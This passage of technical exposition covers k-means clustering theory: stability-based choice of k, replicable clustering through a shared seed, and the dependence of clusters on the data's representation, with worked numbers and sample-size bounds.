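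Shamir and Tishby (2010), in *Stability and model selection in k-means clustering*, accept that the disagreement tends to zero for every k but point out that its size still depends on k. They multiply the disagreement by √n and prove that this scaled disagreement converges to a distribution, which they describe exactly. The centres fluctuate by order 1/√n, and the boundaries between clusters move with them. Only the points in the thin strips between the old and new boundaries change cluster. The scaled disagreement is therefore low when the density along the boundaries is low, and it tends to be high when the risk surface is flat near the optimum, because the centres then move further. The theorem assumes that the centres converge to a single solution, around which the matrix of second derivatives is positive definite.

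For data on a line, one can calculate the limit by hand. The table shows the resulting expected disagreement between two independent samples. For k = 3 on the two intervals, the expected value accounts for the chance that the samples split different intervals.

| Data | k | Disagreement, 10,000 points each | Disagreement, 1,000,000 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 2 | 0.33% | 0.033% |
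| Uniform on [0, 1] | 3 | 0.94% | 0.094% |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 4 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 10 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Two intervals, weights 50:50 | 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Two intervals, weights 50:50 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Two intervals, weights 50:50 | 4 | 0.46% | 0.046% |
| Two intervals, weights 49:51 | 3 | 8.8% | 0.023% |

On the two intervals, k = 2 is the most stable choice at every sample size, because its boundary lies in the empty gap between them. This supports Shamir and Tishby's reply, since more data does not make the comparison meaningless. But k = 2 is also the most stable choice on the uniform data, which have no groups, so a user who picks the k with the lowest instability gets an answer whether or not the data have groups.

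A common correction for this, which von Luxburg describes, is to divide the instability by its value on reference data without clusters. If both the data and the reference are uniform, the ratio is about 1 for every k, so no k stands out. However, von Luxburg knows of no convincing study comparing the versions of the procedure, and reports that such corrections often had no effect in practice.

The near-tie in the last row shows a different problem. With 10,000 points, k = 3 appears far less stable than k = 4, but with a million it appears more stable. Shamir and Tishby prove that no sample size is large enough to rule out such reversals for all distributions. For any sample size, they construct a distribution for which the scaled instability at k = 3 tends to zero as the sample grows. Yet at some larger sample size, two clusterings of that distribution disagree on more than a quarter of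 the population with probability at least 1/3. They call the construction highly artificial, but an imbalance of one percentage point between two intervals has a similar effect at ordinary sample sizes.

Measuring instability from data adds further noise. Shamir and Tishby consider a simple estimate, obtained by clustering two samples and counting how often the two clusterings disagree on a third. If the scaled instability of one k is R times that of another, with R above 3, this estimate ranks them wrongly in large samples with probability at most (0.3 + 3 log R)/R. This bound is 72 per cent for R = 10 and 14 per cent for R = 100. Averaging over many pairs of samples should do better. They also stress that the theorem concerns finding the most stable k, which need not be good in any other sense.

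Their simulations with three Gaussian clusters support this. The most stable choice was k = 3 when the clusters were well separated, but k = 2 when they were close together. In another simulation, all three clusters were separate, but one lay further from the other two. Again k = 2 was the most stable, so the method merged two distinct groups.

High instability is easier to interpret than low instability. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) bounded instability by the probability mass in a narrow strip around the cluster boundaries, so an unstable clustering probably cuts through dense regions. A clustering that cuts through dense regions can still be stable, because its centres may fluctuate parallel to a boundary and leave it in place. Von Luxburg considers these cases artificial and concludes that stability mainly detects a k that is too large. When k is too small, exact k-means usually merges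 the same clusters each time and looks stable. The ordinary algorithm may behave differently because its random starting points can also make the clusterings disagree. Von Luxburg regards the 2006 conclusion as largely an artifact of assuming exact minimization.

### Exact agreement through a shared seed

Some users need two analyses to agree exactly, for instance so that another team can replicate a published result. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Clustering*, show that this is possible for k-means and k-median. They call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples return exactly the same partition with probability at least 1 − ρ when both runs use the same random seed. Ben-David's method of choosing centres from the sample cannot satisfy this definition on continuous data, because two samples have no points in common.

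Rounding shows why a shared seed helps. Suppose two analysts each draw 10,000 points from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and round their sample mean to a grid with spacing 0.1. Before rounding, their means differ by about 0.003 on average. If the grid is fixed and 0.5 is halfway between two grid values, their rounded means differ half of the time. They differ 3.3 per cent of the time if the shared seed shifts the grid by a random amount, because a halfway point then rarely falls between the two means. Rounding moves the centre by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to a risk of 0.083.

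For k centres in d dimensions, agreement is much more expensive. Esfandiari and colleagues start from an ordinary algorithm with approximation ratio β. Their first result returns centres whose cost is within (1 + ε)β of the optimum, with probability 0.99, from a sample of order

poly(k/(ρ · OPT)) · (2D/ε)^(O(d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where poly stands for an unspecified polynomial, OPT is the lowest possible risk and D is the diameter of the unit cube, √d for Euclidean distance. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.5, the second factor is about 100 billion, even if the exponent is exactly d.

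For Euclidean distance, a second result replaces the exponential dependence on d with a polynomial one. The sample size is then of order

poly(d/OPT) · (k/ρ)^(O(log log(k/ρ))).

The objective value is within an unspecified constant times β of the optimum, and the output is a function that assigns each point to a cluster, without explicit centres. Both results require a larger sample as OPT shrinks, because a relative guarantee requires a sampling error well below OPT.

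On the disc, a replicable algorithm gives both analysts the same dividing line, but the seed determines its direction, so a third analyst with another seed may get a different line. Exact agreement is possible for every k, as Esfandiari and colleagues point out, so it is no better evidence of the right number of clusters than ordinary stability is. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same centres is also perfectly replicable.

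### Groups depend on the representation

Even if k-means finds the same groups again, they may not be real. The k-means objective depends on how one measures the data. MacQueen's rectangle is 2.2 by 2, and its best two centres are the midpoints of the short sides. If one records the shorter dimension in units that make its values 1.2 times as large, the rectangle becomes 2.2 by 2.4, and the best clustering pairs the corners the other way. This change of unit alone moves half of the points to a different cluster.

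Ashtiani and Ben-David (2015), in *Representation Learning for Clustering*, note that for any division of a finite data set into k groups, some representation makes that division the optimal k-means clustering. One such representation maps each group to its own single point, which makes the k-means objective zero. A low risk therefore shows that the groups are compact in the chosen representation, but the reasons for choosing that representation must come from outside the data.

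Ashtiani and Ben-David propose to get this information from the user. Their example is a customer service centre that wants to group incoming requests but has too many to sort by hand, so the user sorts a random sample. For each representation in a candidate class, the algorithm runs k-means on the full data set and checks how well the resulting clusters agree with the user's groups on the sample. It keeps the representation whose clusters agree best.

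The class of candidate representations must be limited, since an unrestricted search could fit any grouping of the sample, just as a search over unrestricted partitions overfits. The disagreement with the user's groups must converge uniformly over this class. If its sample and population values differ by at most ε/2 for every candidate, the chosen representation's disagreement is within ε of the lowest in the class, by the same factor of two as for the excess risk.

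The proof needs a stronger form of uniqueness. Under every candidate representation, any partition whose k-means cost is within η of the lowest must disagree with the best partition by less than ε. This rules out near-ties like the one on the two intervals. Two representations that place the points close together on average, within η/12, then lead to clusterings that disagree by less than 2ε. A net of representations thus provides a net of clusterings. Matching the cluster labels multiplies its size by at most k!, which adds a term of order k log k to its logarithm. For linear maps from d_1 to d_2 dimensions, the user has to sort a number of points of order

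(k + d_1 · d_2 + log(1/δ))/ε²,

up to logarithms of k and 1/η.

For ten clusters, maps from 20 dimensions to two, ε = 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 5,500 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a lot to sort by hand, but the number does not grow with the size of the data set. The computation may be even harder, because the method needs the exact k-means solution on the full data for every candidate map. Ashtiani and Ben-David use the method only to prove the bound and leave its running time open.

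Choosing from a short list of candidate representations is more practical. With 100 representations and three clusters, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that about 2,340 sorted points are enough to estimate the share of misplaced points to within 0.05 for every candidate, at 99 per cent confidence. The representation with the lowest estimate then misplaces at most 10 percentage points more of the data than the best on the list. If even the best one misplaces 40 per cent, the sorted sample is enough to detect this, but the k-means risk could still be low for all 100.
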